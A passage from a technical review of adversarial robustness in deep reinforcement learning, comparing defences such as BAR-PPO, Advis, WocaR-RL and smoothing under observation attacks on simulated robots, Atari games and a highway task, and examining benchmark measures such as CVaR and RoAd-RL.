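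The paper attributes this to the strongest attacker, which makes good policies harder to reach. Suppose action 1 is best in two neighbouring states, and the agent takes it with probability 0.9 in the first and 0.5 in the second. The attacker always shows the agent the second state, so the agent gains nothing by raising the probability in the first. In an environment with two states and two actions, maximin training led about a third of starting policies to a poor policy. The paper also proves that the set of robust policies can consist of two regions joined at a single policy, which makes it hard to move from one region to the other through gradual changes.

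The proposed remedy, BARPO, trains against a less extreme attacker, which maximises Kullback–Leibler divergence, as MAD does, instead of minimising return. In the intrinsic model, this leaves the best policy unchanged. The paper justifies the substitution by proving that when an attacker follows the gradient of the agent's value, the damage is at least roughly proportional to the divergence it causes. However, the attack that causes the most divergence may not do the most damage, as the fenced road example shows.

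The practical version, BAR-PPO, adds the ordinary PPO objective. The next table gives each method's clean score and its lowest score under six attacks, including SA-RL and PA-AD, for the median of 17 trained agents.

| Robot | Ordinary PPO | Maximin | SA-PPO | WocaR-PPO | BAR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,518 / 1,286 | 3,629 / 1,171 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,226 / 1,064 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
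| Half Cheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 4,723 / 2,270 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,367 / 2,355 | 4,069 / 1,830 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

BAR-PPO's lowest score was higher than the other methods' lowest scores on every robot, though only narrowly on Hopper. It did not score highest under every attack. On Ant, SA-PPO scored 4,227 under the SA-RL attack, compared with 3,367 for BAR-PPO, and also scored higher without an attack.

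The ordinary PPO objective accounts for part of the gain. Adding it to maximin training too brought the clean scores on three robots to within 7% of BAR-PPO's or above them. BAR-PPO's lowest scores under attack were still higher, by 8% on Walker2d, 19% on Hopper, 138% on Ant and 193% on Half Cheetah. The change of attacker therefore seems to matter most on Ant and Half Cheetah.

These results support half of the paper's explanation. BAR-PPO beat maximin training with and without an attacker, so maximin training had not found the best achievable policies, and this failure explains part of the clean return its agents lost. The results do not show that better training removes the tradeoff between clean return and robustness. BAR-PPO still lost between 34% and 64% of its clean score under the worst attack. On two robots, adding the ordinary objective to BARPO raised clean returns but reduced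 robustness. On Walker2d, it cut the lowest attacked score from about 3,470 to 2,699.

### How often real tasks break the assumption

The argument that violations are rare starts from a theorem in the 2024 paper. If $Q^*$ is continuous almost everywhere, a state can violate the assumption only when it lies within $\epsilon$ of a tie between best actions or of a jump in $Q^*$. Li and colleagues estimate that these states fill around $\epsilon^d$ of the state space, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. For an image with thousands of pixels, that would be practically zero.

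The estimate holds if ties occur only at a few isolated points. But when $Q^*$ is continuous and different actions are best in different regions, the best actions tie everywhere along the boundary between the regions. In two or more dimensions this boundary is a line or surface, and the volume of the band around it shrinks in proportion to $\epsilon$, much more slowly than $\epsilon^d$.

The band can even fill most of the space. For example, the best action might depend on whether the average brightness of a greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels, the size used in the Atari tests, is above or below one half. If every pixel is random, an attack that changes each pixel by at most 1/255 can move about 75% of images across the boundary.

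Game frames are not random images. When the ball moves in Pong, some pixels change by many brightness levels, so an attack that changes each pixel by at most one level can't turn one frame into the other. For games like this, the assumption requires only that no altered image could have come from two real frames with different best moves. Li and colleagues show example frames from Pong, Freeway and Road Runner in which the attack leaves the best move unchanged. Counting every violation would require $Q^*$, which nobody has for these games.

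One indirect measure is the share of frames in which bounds guarantee that no attack can change the agent's action. SA-DQN played Pong perfectly with every frame guaranteed, so Pong has a policy that is both optimal and robust at 1/255, at least in the games tested. CAR-DQN had the guarantee for 98.6% of frames in Pong, 98.1% in Freeway and 97.4% in Bank Heist, with scores close to or above the ordinary agent's. In Road Runner it had the guarantee for 76.0% of frames, and the agent in the ablation had it for 94.7%. These figures can make the agents look less robust than they are, because loose bounds can leave a frame without a guarantee even when no attack would change the action.

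Training for larger budgets seems to lower the clean score. In Road Runner, CAR-DQN's clean score was 49,398 with a training budget of 1/255, 47,348 with 3/255 and 42,545 with 5/255. Either more neighbouring frames need different moves at the larger budgets, or training becomes harder, and the scores alone don't show which.

Outside Atari, the assumption is much less likely to hold. In the small grid with traps, neighbouring cells often need different moves. The same problem arises for a car whose position error is larger than its distance from a cliff edge. In tasks like these, a policy that takes a safer route gives up some clean return.

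## What the measurements show about attack success and damage

Most experiments report only an agent's return under attack, which doesn't show how often attacks succeeded or how much damage each successful attack did. In their regret paper, Belaire and colleagues measure the two separately in one small test on the simulated highway.

### Success rates and scores on the highway

The test used the Strategically Timed attack, which waits until the agent strongly prefers its best action to its worst. Belaire and colleagues recorded the number of attempts, the success rate (the share of attempts that changed the selected action), and the agent's score. They report that all five agents score about 22 without an attacker. The last two columns of the table below give the number of successful attacks (attempts times success rate) and the loss per success (the drop in score from 22 divided by the number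 of successful attacks).

| Agent | Attempts | Success rate | Score | Successful attacks | Loss per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIAL | 6 | 5% | 4.16 | 0.3 | 59 |
| WocaR | 6 | 12% | 6.63 | 0.72 | 21 |
| RAD-DRN | 6 | 40% | 9.9 | 2.4 | 5.0 |
| RAD-PPO | 7 | 10% | 18 | 0.7 | 5.7 |
| RAD-CHT | 8 | 60% | 20.1 | 4.8 | 0.4 |

RADIAL had the lowest attack success rate but also the lowest score under attack, while RAD-CHT had the highest of both. WocaR and RAD-PPO had nearly equal attack success rates, but RAD-PPO scored 18 points under attack and WocaR scored 6.63.

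The evidence is limited, though, because the table covers six to eight attempts per agent and gives no measure of spread. None of the percentages corresponds to a whole number of attacks, so they are probably averages over several episodes, but Belaire and colleagues don't explain the averaging.

If the success figures are averages per episode, RADIAL's row is inconsistent. With 0.3 successes per episode, at least 70% of episodes contain no successful attack. A failed attack leaves the action unchanged, so those episodes should still score about 22 and contribute 15.4 to the overall average. For that average to be 4.16, the other episodes would have to score about −37 or lower, whereas the lowest average score in the paper's main results for this task is 2.42. Perhaps the success rate and the score come from different sets of episodes, or "success" means something narrower than a changed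 action.

RADIAL also started from a higher clean score than the other four agents, so it lost even more than the table shows. In the main results, its clean score on the highway is 28.55, and the others score between 21.0 and 24.9.

Some of RAD-PPO's lead over WocaR may come from its training algorithm, PPO. RADIAL and WocaR were DQNs in this test, and without any defence, PPO scored 13.63 against a learned attacker on the same highway, while a DQN scored 3.68. RAD-DRN is a fairer comparison with WocaR. It scored higher despite more than three times as many successful attacks, but it still lost over half its score. RAD-CHT trains against attackers, so its results of 60% and 20.1 are weak evidence about adversary-agnostic training.

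A defence can raise the average loss per successful attack without increasing the total loss. Suppose 100 attacks succeed against an undefended agent, of which 90 do no damage and ten reduce its score by 10 points each. The average loss is 1 point. A defence that blocks only the 90 harmless attacks raises the average to 10 points, but the agent still loses 100 points in total. Readers therefore need the total loss to interpret the success rate and the loss per success. RADIAL's total loss was large in these measurements.

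Belaire and colleagues also varied the intensity of the Strategically Timed and Critical Point attacks in broader tests. They report that the regret agents did best in every domain and that smoothing failed more often as the attacks intensified. These tests give only scores, so they separate frequency from damage only in the highway table.

### Testing each agent against 2,328 attackers

In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (September 2026), Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou report a much larger test. They measured only return, but they tried hard to find each agent's worst attacker. They trained six defences with PPO for 2 million steps each, using the same small network and three training runs per defence. They then tested each agent against 1,296 PA-AD attackers, 600 SA-RL attackers and 432 Robust SARSA attackers, running each attack for 1,000 episodes. Testing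 all six defences took about 8,292 processor-hours per robot.

The next table gives the clean return and the return under the most damaging attacker, with standard deviations.

| Defence | Half Cheetah, clean | Half Cheetah, worst | Hopper, clean | Hopper, worst | Walker2d, clean | Walker2d, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | 4,903 ± 36 | 3,796 ± 92 | 3,555 ± 5 | 1,129 ± 917 | 6,129 ± 883 | 401 ± 2,097 |
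| RADIAL | 4,054 ± 522 | 4,028 ± 533 | 3,487 ± 76 | 859 ± 52 | 3,114 ± 188 | 543 ± 658 |
| ATLA | 5,401 ± 794 | 343 ± 470 | 3,261 ± 2 | 869 ± 52 | 6,132 ± 344 | 222 ± 1,862 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 ± 735 | 1,934 ± 1,098 | 3,106 ± 3 | 615 ± 71 | 5,781 ± 127 | 1,624 ± 1,286 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 ± 412 | −89 ± 162 | 3,317 ± 1 | 596 ± 499 | 6,403 ± 294 | 185 ± 1,907 |
| Advis | 4,781 ± 183 | 4,111 ± 729 | 2,600 ± 413 | 1,569 ± 267 | 4,627 ± 907 | 2,155 ± 1,463 |

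Advis, which estimates attacked returns by reweighting clean episodes, had the highest worst-case return on all three robots. On Half Cheetah it led RADIAL by 83 points, far less than either agent's spread, so the two were effectively tied. Its lead on Walker2d was larger but also uncertain, given the spread of 1,463.

Advis was more robust than smoothing but had a lower return when there was no attack. On Hopper, its clean return was the lowest of the six, 27% below smoothing's. Advis has a higher average return than smoothing only if the most damaging attacker is present in more than 28% of episodes on Half Cheetah, 46% on Walker2d and 68% on Hopper. A designer who expects attacks to be rare would do better with smoothing on all three robots.

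RADIAL's result on Half Cheetah also shows why a small drop in score under attack isn't enough. The worst attacker lowered RADIAL's score by only 26 points, compared with 670 for Advis, but Advis scored higher both with and without an attacker.

Andam and colleagues chose each defence's final training settings by testing the remaining candidates against the full set of attackers. They then used the same attackers to produce the published scores, so those scores are probably a little too high. Advis may have benefited more than the other defences from this selection, since it has three possible losses and several ways of estimating the return.

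### Whether WocaR-RL kept its smoothing term

Under attack on Half Cheetah, WocaR-RL scored −88.8, while smoothing alone scored 3,795.7. WocaR-RL normally combines a worst-case value term with a smoothing penalty. If the tested version had both, its much lower score would be strong evidence against the value term.

The appendix gives conflicting evidence about whether WocaR-RL was trained with the smoothing penalty. Its pseudocode for WocaR-RL includes the penalty, with a separate weight. But according to the main text, no smoothing loss was added to the other methods, in order to isolate what each contributes, and the list of settings for WocaR-RL includes only one robustness weight. The timings are consistent with training without the penalty. The smoothing method spent about 27% of its training time computing bounds, while WocaR-RL spent 0.4%.

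The group's other 2026 paper, *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, provides strong evidence that WocaR-RL was tested without its smoothing penalty. It lists the same three worst-case scores, to the nearest point, for an agent trained with the worst-case term alone. Adding a smoothing penalty raised the scores on Half Cheetah and Walker2d above Advis's, so Advis's lead on those robots depends on testing WocaR-RL without that penalty.

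The −88.8 is therefore the result of using a worst-case value term on its own. A likely reason is that the term makes actions with a high worst-case value more likely on clean observations but doesn't directly reduce the number of actions an attacker can trigger. Choosing among ways of running can't protect Half Cheetah if all of them leave it vulnerable to a long series of wrong movements.

Advis's loss differs because it includes the worst-case action probabilities. Training can therefore improve the estimated return either by changing the route or by making the policy less sensitive to changes in its observations, which narrows the gap between clean and worst-case probabilities. So Advis's good results without a separate smoothing penalty don't show that a safer route was enough.

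### Averages that hide a collapse

An agent can have a good average score over many attackers even if a few of them make it fail catastrophically. Andam and colleagues give an example with five agents and 432 settings of the PA-AD attack. The agent with the highest mean and median scores failed catastrophically against some attackers, while a lower-ranked agent never did.

One proposed measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which comes from finance. At level $\alpha$, it is the agent's average return against the worst fraction $\alpha$ of attackers. Suppose agent A earns 4,000 against 97 attackers and nothing against three, while agent B earns 3,500 against all 100. A has the higher mean, 3,880. At $\alpha = 0.05$, which covers the worst five attackers, A averages 1,600 and B 3,500. At $\alpha = 0.5$, which covers the worst 50, A is ahead again with 3,760. The choice of $\alpha$ therefore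 has to reflect how much a rare failure matters in the application.

In the main comparison, Advis had the highest CVaR on Half Cheetah and Hopper at every level from 1% to 10%. On Walker2d, it beat smoothing only at levels up to about 2%, or roughly 47 of the 2,328 attackers, and smoothing did better at higher levels. Smoothing's very low worst score of 401 therefore reflects a few dozen attackers rather than a general weakness.

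Andam and colleagues published exact CVaR figures only for a smaller test that used A3C, an older training algorithm, instead of PPO, and only Robust SARSA attackers. Each cell lists the worst return, then CVaR at 1% and 5%.

| Robot | Smoothing | RADIAL | Advis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 3,638 / 3,678 / 3,877 | 4,045 / 4,058 / 4,146 | 4,164 / 4,175 / 4,186 |
| Hopper | 992 / 995 / 999 | 955 / 980 / 1,016 | 996 / 1,008 / 1,022 |
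| Walker2d | 714 / 750 / 993 | 1,726 / 1,745 / 1,766 | 2,170 / 2,263 / 2,437 |

Advis leads throughout, but by a large margin only on Walker2d. On Hopper, the three methods are too close to rank reliably. Smoothing beats RADIAL on the worst return and loses to it on CVaR at 5%, but both differences are well within the spreads.

These figures still leave out failures that occur in less than a quarter of episodes. CVaR here averages over attackers, and each attacker's entry is an interquartile mean, which discards the best and worst quarters of the episodes. On the cliff road, an attack that succeeded on 20% of trips would reduce the average return to −12, but the interquartile mean would still be 10. Taking CVaR over episodes as well as attackers would include these crashes, which a test of a self-driving car should reveal.

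### Why the rankings change between studies

One method's results can vary widely between studies, as they do for WocaR-PPO. The table lists its Half Cheetah scores from each study, including the lowest score across that study's main attacks.

| Study | Clean | Lowest under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, 2022 | 6,032 | 4,269 |
| Belaire and colleagues, 2024 | 3,993 | 3,475 |
| Belaire and colleagues, 2025 | 5,220 | 3,475 |
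| *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, 2025 | 4,723 | 2,270 |
| Andam and colleagues, 2026, without smoothing | 5,666 | −89 |

The missing smoothing term explains much of the difference in the last row. The other differences have several possible causes, and the published results don't show how much each contributes.

One cause is that the same attacker training settings can work well against some defences and badly against others. Andam and colleagues trained PA-AD with 432 combinations of settings against each of six defences and listed the strongest 5% for each. The lists had low Jaccard similarity, which is the number of combinations on both lists divided by the number on at least one. An attacker tuned against one defence can therefore make another look safer than it is.

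A small search also underestimates the damage an attack can do. When Andam and colleagues attacked PA-ATLA agents with 7, 14, 28 or 56 randomly chosen settings of Robust SARSA, no search found a stronger attack than their full grid did, though the larger searches came closer. Earlier studies typically used between 30 and 216 attackers.

The type of attack can matter as much as its settings. On Walker2d, PA-ATLA scored 4,701 under SA-RL and 3,737 under PA-AD, while Advis scored 2,155 and 3,620. A study that used only those two attacks would have ranked PA-ATLA first by a wide margin. The order reverses under Robust SARSA, an attack PA-ATLA doesn't train against, where PA-ATLA scored 1,624 and Advis scored 3,190.

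Baseline scores are another source of confusion. The clean and attacked scores in Belaire and colleagues' 2025 paper probably come from different agents, because the paper seems to reuse attacked scores from 2024 while some of the clean scores beside them changed. WocaR's clean score on Half Cheetah rose from 3,993 to 5,220, so its loss under the more damaging attack grew from 13% to 33% even though its attacked score stayed the same. Ordinary PPO's clean score on Walker2d also rose, from 3,635 to 5,002.

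The attack budgets don't always match either. Belaire and colleagues copied CAR-DQN's Atari scores from its original publication, which used a PGD budget of about 0.02, and placed them beside scores they list at 0.1. They mark the difference in a note. CAR-DQN's score of 43,286 in Road Runner is slightly above A3B's 42,645, but if both budgets are right, A3B was tested against perturbations five times as large.

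Published code often departs from the published method, too. Andam and colleagues report these examples:

- The original smoothing code contains an error in its noisy gradient search. Early in training, when the attack budget is small, the noise nearly vanishes. The search then starts at a point where the gradient is zero and barely moves. Later projects built on this code and inherited the error.
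- RADIAL's code uses a different loss from the one in its paper. It takes the least favourable result from the lowest, highest and current action probabilities.
- WocaR-RL's code leaves out the state-importance weights, although its paper credits them with making the agent more robust. It also computes the triggerable actions for a budget of 0.01 on every robot, when the attacks on Half Cheetah use 0.15.
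- PA-ATLA's code attacks robots with a formula that its paper recommends for discrete actions.

Andam and colleagues rewrote all the methods in a single library, advrl, and corrected several of these departures. Their versions are easier to compare, but they are not the programs that produced the original results. For example, their WocaR-RL critic uses the full attack budget by the end of training. On Half Cheetah, this budget is 15 times the original value, which may make the critic far more pessimistic. The new tests also use current versions of the simulated robots, which differ from the discontinued ones in earlier studies.

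The researchers who propose a method usually run the comparison that places it first. Liang and colleagues found WocaR-RL best in 2022, Belaire and colleagues favoured regret in 2024 and beliefs in 2025, and Andam and colleagues favoured Advis in 2026. This needn't involve bad faith, since researchers know how to tune their own method and tend to notice when it underperforms, but can easily miss a poorly tuned baseline. The 2026 comparison reduces this problem by searching over settings for every defence, but it isn't independent.

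### Brightness, blur and rotation

All these tests limit how much an attacker may change each pixel or sensor reading. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023), Ezgi Korkmaz examines changes that look just as minor to a person but don't stay within such a limit. They include increasing the brightness or contrast, blurring the image, adding compression artefacts, shifting the image by one or two pixels, and rotating it by a few degrees. None requires knowledge of the agent's network.

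Small changes to the image greatly lowered the scores of ordinary Atari agents. Rotating the image by 1.4 degrees reduced an agent's score in Bank Heist to 2. In Pong, shifting it by two pixels along one axis and one pixel along the other reduced the score to −21, the worst possible.

Korkmaz then tested SA-DQN and RADIAL agents. The paper calls them adversarially trained, though both methods smooth the policy and collect only clean episodes. With the same changes, nearly every agent in Bank Heist and Pong lost at least 88% of the range between its clean score and the game's minimum. The exception was blur, where SA-DQN lost 0.3% of that range in Bank Heist, while RADIAL and the ordinary agent each lost 98%. SA-DQN also did best of the three with blur in Pong. Most of the changes ruined the scores of all three agents, so these results don't show that smoothing makes agents more fragile.

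The evidence for that conclusion comes from varying the strength of the changes. Raising the brightness by between 3.1 and 20 levels made a smoothed agent collapse but had a negligible effect on an ordinary one. Korkmaz found similar differences for contrast, rotation and compression artefacts. This may be because gradient attacks mainly add fine detail to an image, while a brightness change alters broad areas, so training against gradient attacks could leave an agent more exposed to brightness changes.

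A brightness increase of 3.1 levels is about three times the usual training budget of 1/255, or one level, so these agents had no guarantee against it. The result still shows a practical limit of that guarantee, because ordinary changes in lighting can easily exceed one level.

Korkmaz's tests don't include agents trained on worst-case value, regret or beliefs. In principle, taking a route on which wrong actions do little damage should help, regardless of what causes those actions. But these objectives also compare states within an assumed budget, so training may not account for a dangerous state that resembles the current one only after a rotation.

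### What the RoAd-RL benchmark measures

*RoAd-RL* (June 2026) covers another kind of defence, in which filters process each observation before a trained policy receives it. One filter averages the last three observations, others round off values or add noise, and a detector replaces suspicious observations with earlier ones. The benchmark combines six agents, four attack conditions (three gradient attacks and no attack), and eight filter settings, including no filter. The resulting 192 combinations cover a lunar-landing task and a highway task, with 600 episodes each.

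Its main measure is the area under the curve of return against attack budget, from 0 to 0.05, divided by the area for the same agent without an attack or filter. A score of 1 means no loss of return. Averaging over budgets can again hide a collapse. An agent that keeps its full return up to a budget of 0.025 and earns nothing at 0.05 would score 0.75, about the same as one that loses a quarter of its return at almost every budget.

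Averaging recent observations helped most in the hardest lunar-landing case, where it raised the score of a soft actor-critic (SAC) agent under PGD from 0.590 to 0.752. Other filters lowered scores more than the attacks did. In the highway task, a SAC agent without a filter kept its full return under PGD, while adding the detector reduced its score to 0.170.

Some high scores are weak evidence of robustness. PPO scored exactly 1.000 in the highway task under every attack and with every filter. A policy that always takes the same action would produce this result, though the benchmark doesn't report which actions the agent took. In the lunar-landing task, PPO scored up to 1.884 because its clean return was so poor that noise could improve it.

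The benchmark includes no learned attackers and none of the training objectives for worst-case value, regret, beliefs or whole trajectories, so it can't currently show which objective works best. Its developers plan to add adversarial training and certified methods.

### Tasks and agents still untested

The 2026 comparison covers a small part of the field. Besides the three main robots, Andam and colleagues tested only Swimmer, a simple swimming robot, on which Advis scored 78.3, smoothing 73.6 and RADIAL 55.6. They excluded Belaire and colleagues' belief-based method because it did not converge. They also left out the regret agents, CAR-PPO, BAR-PPO, VALT and PROTECTED, so no study has tested all the leading methods against the same large set of attackers.

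Tests on image-based tasks have been weaker. In the regret paper, the learned attackers on Atari had little training and could attack only occasionally. RAD-CHT, the agent that was attacked successfully most often and lost the least on the highway, has no results on images because its models needed too much memory for the Atari tests.

None of these comparisons measures success and damage separately on the robots or in Atari games, as the highway test does. On a robot, almost any false reading changes a continuous action slightly, so the success rate depends on how large a change counts as a success. Damage is easier to define. At each attacked step, a researcher could restart the simulator from the true state twice, once with the action the attack caused and once with the action the agent would otherwise have taken, and follow the clean policy afterwards in both runs. The difference in return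 would show how much that one wrong action reduced the return. It would also include damage that comes many steps later, which CCER and C-ACoE can miss during training.
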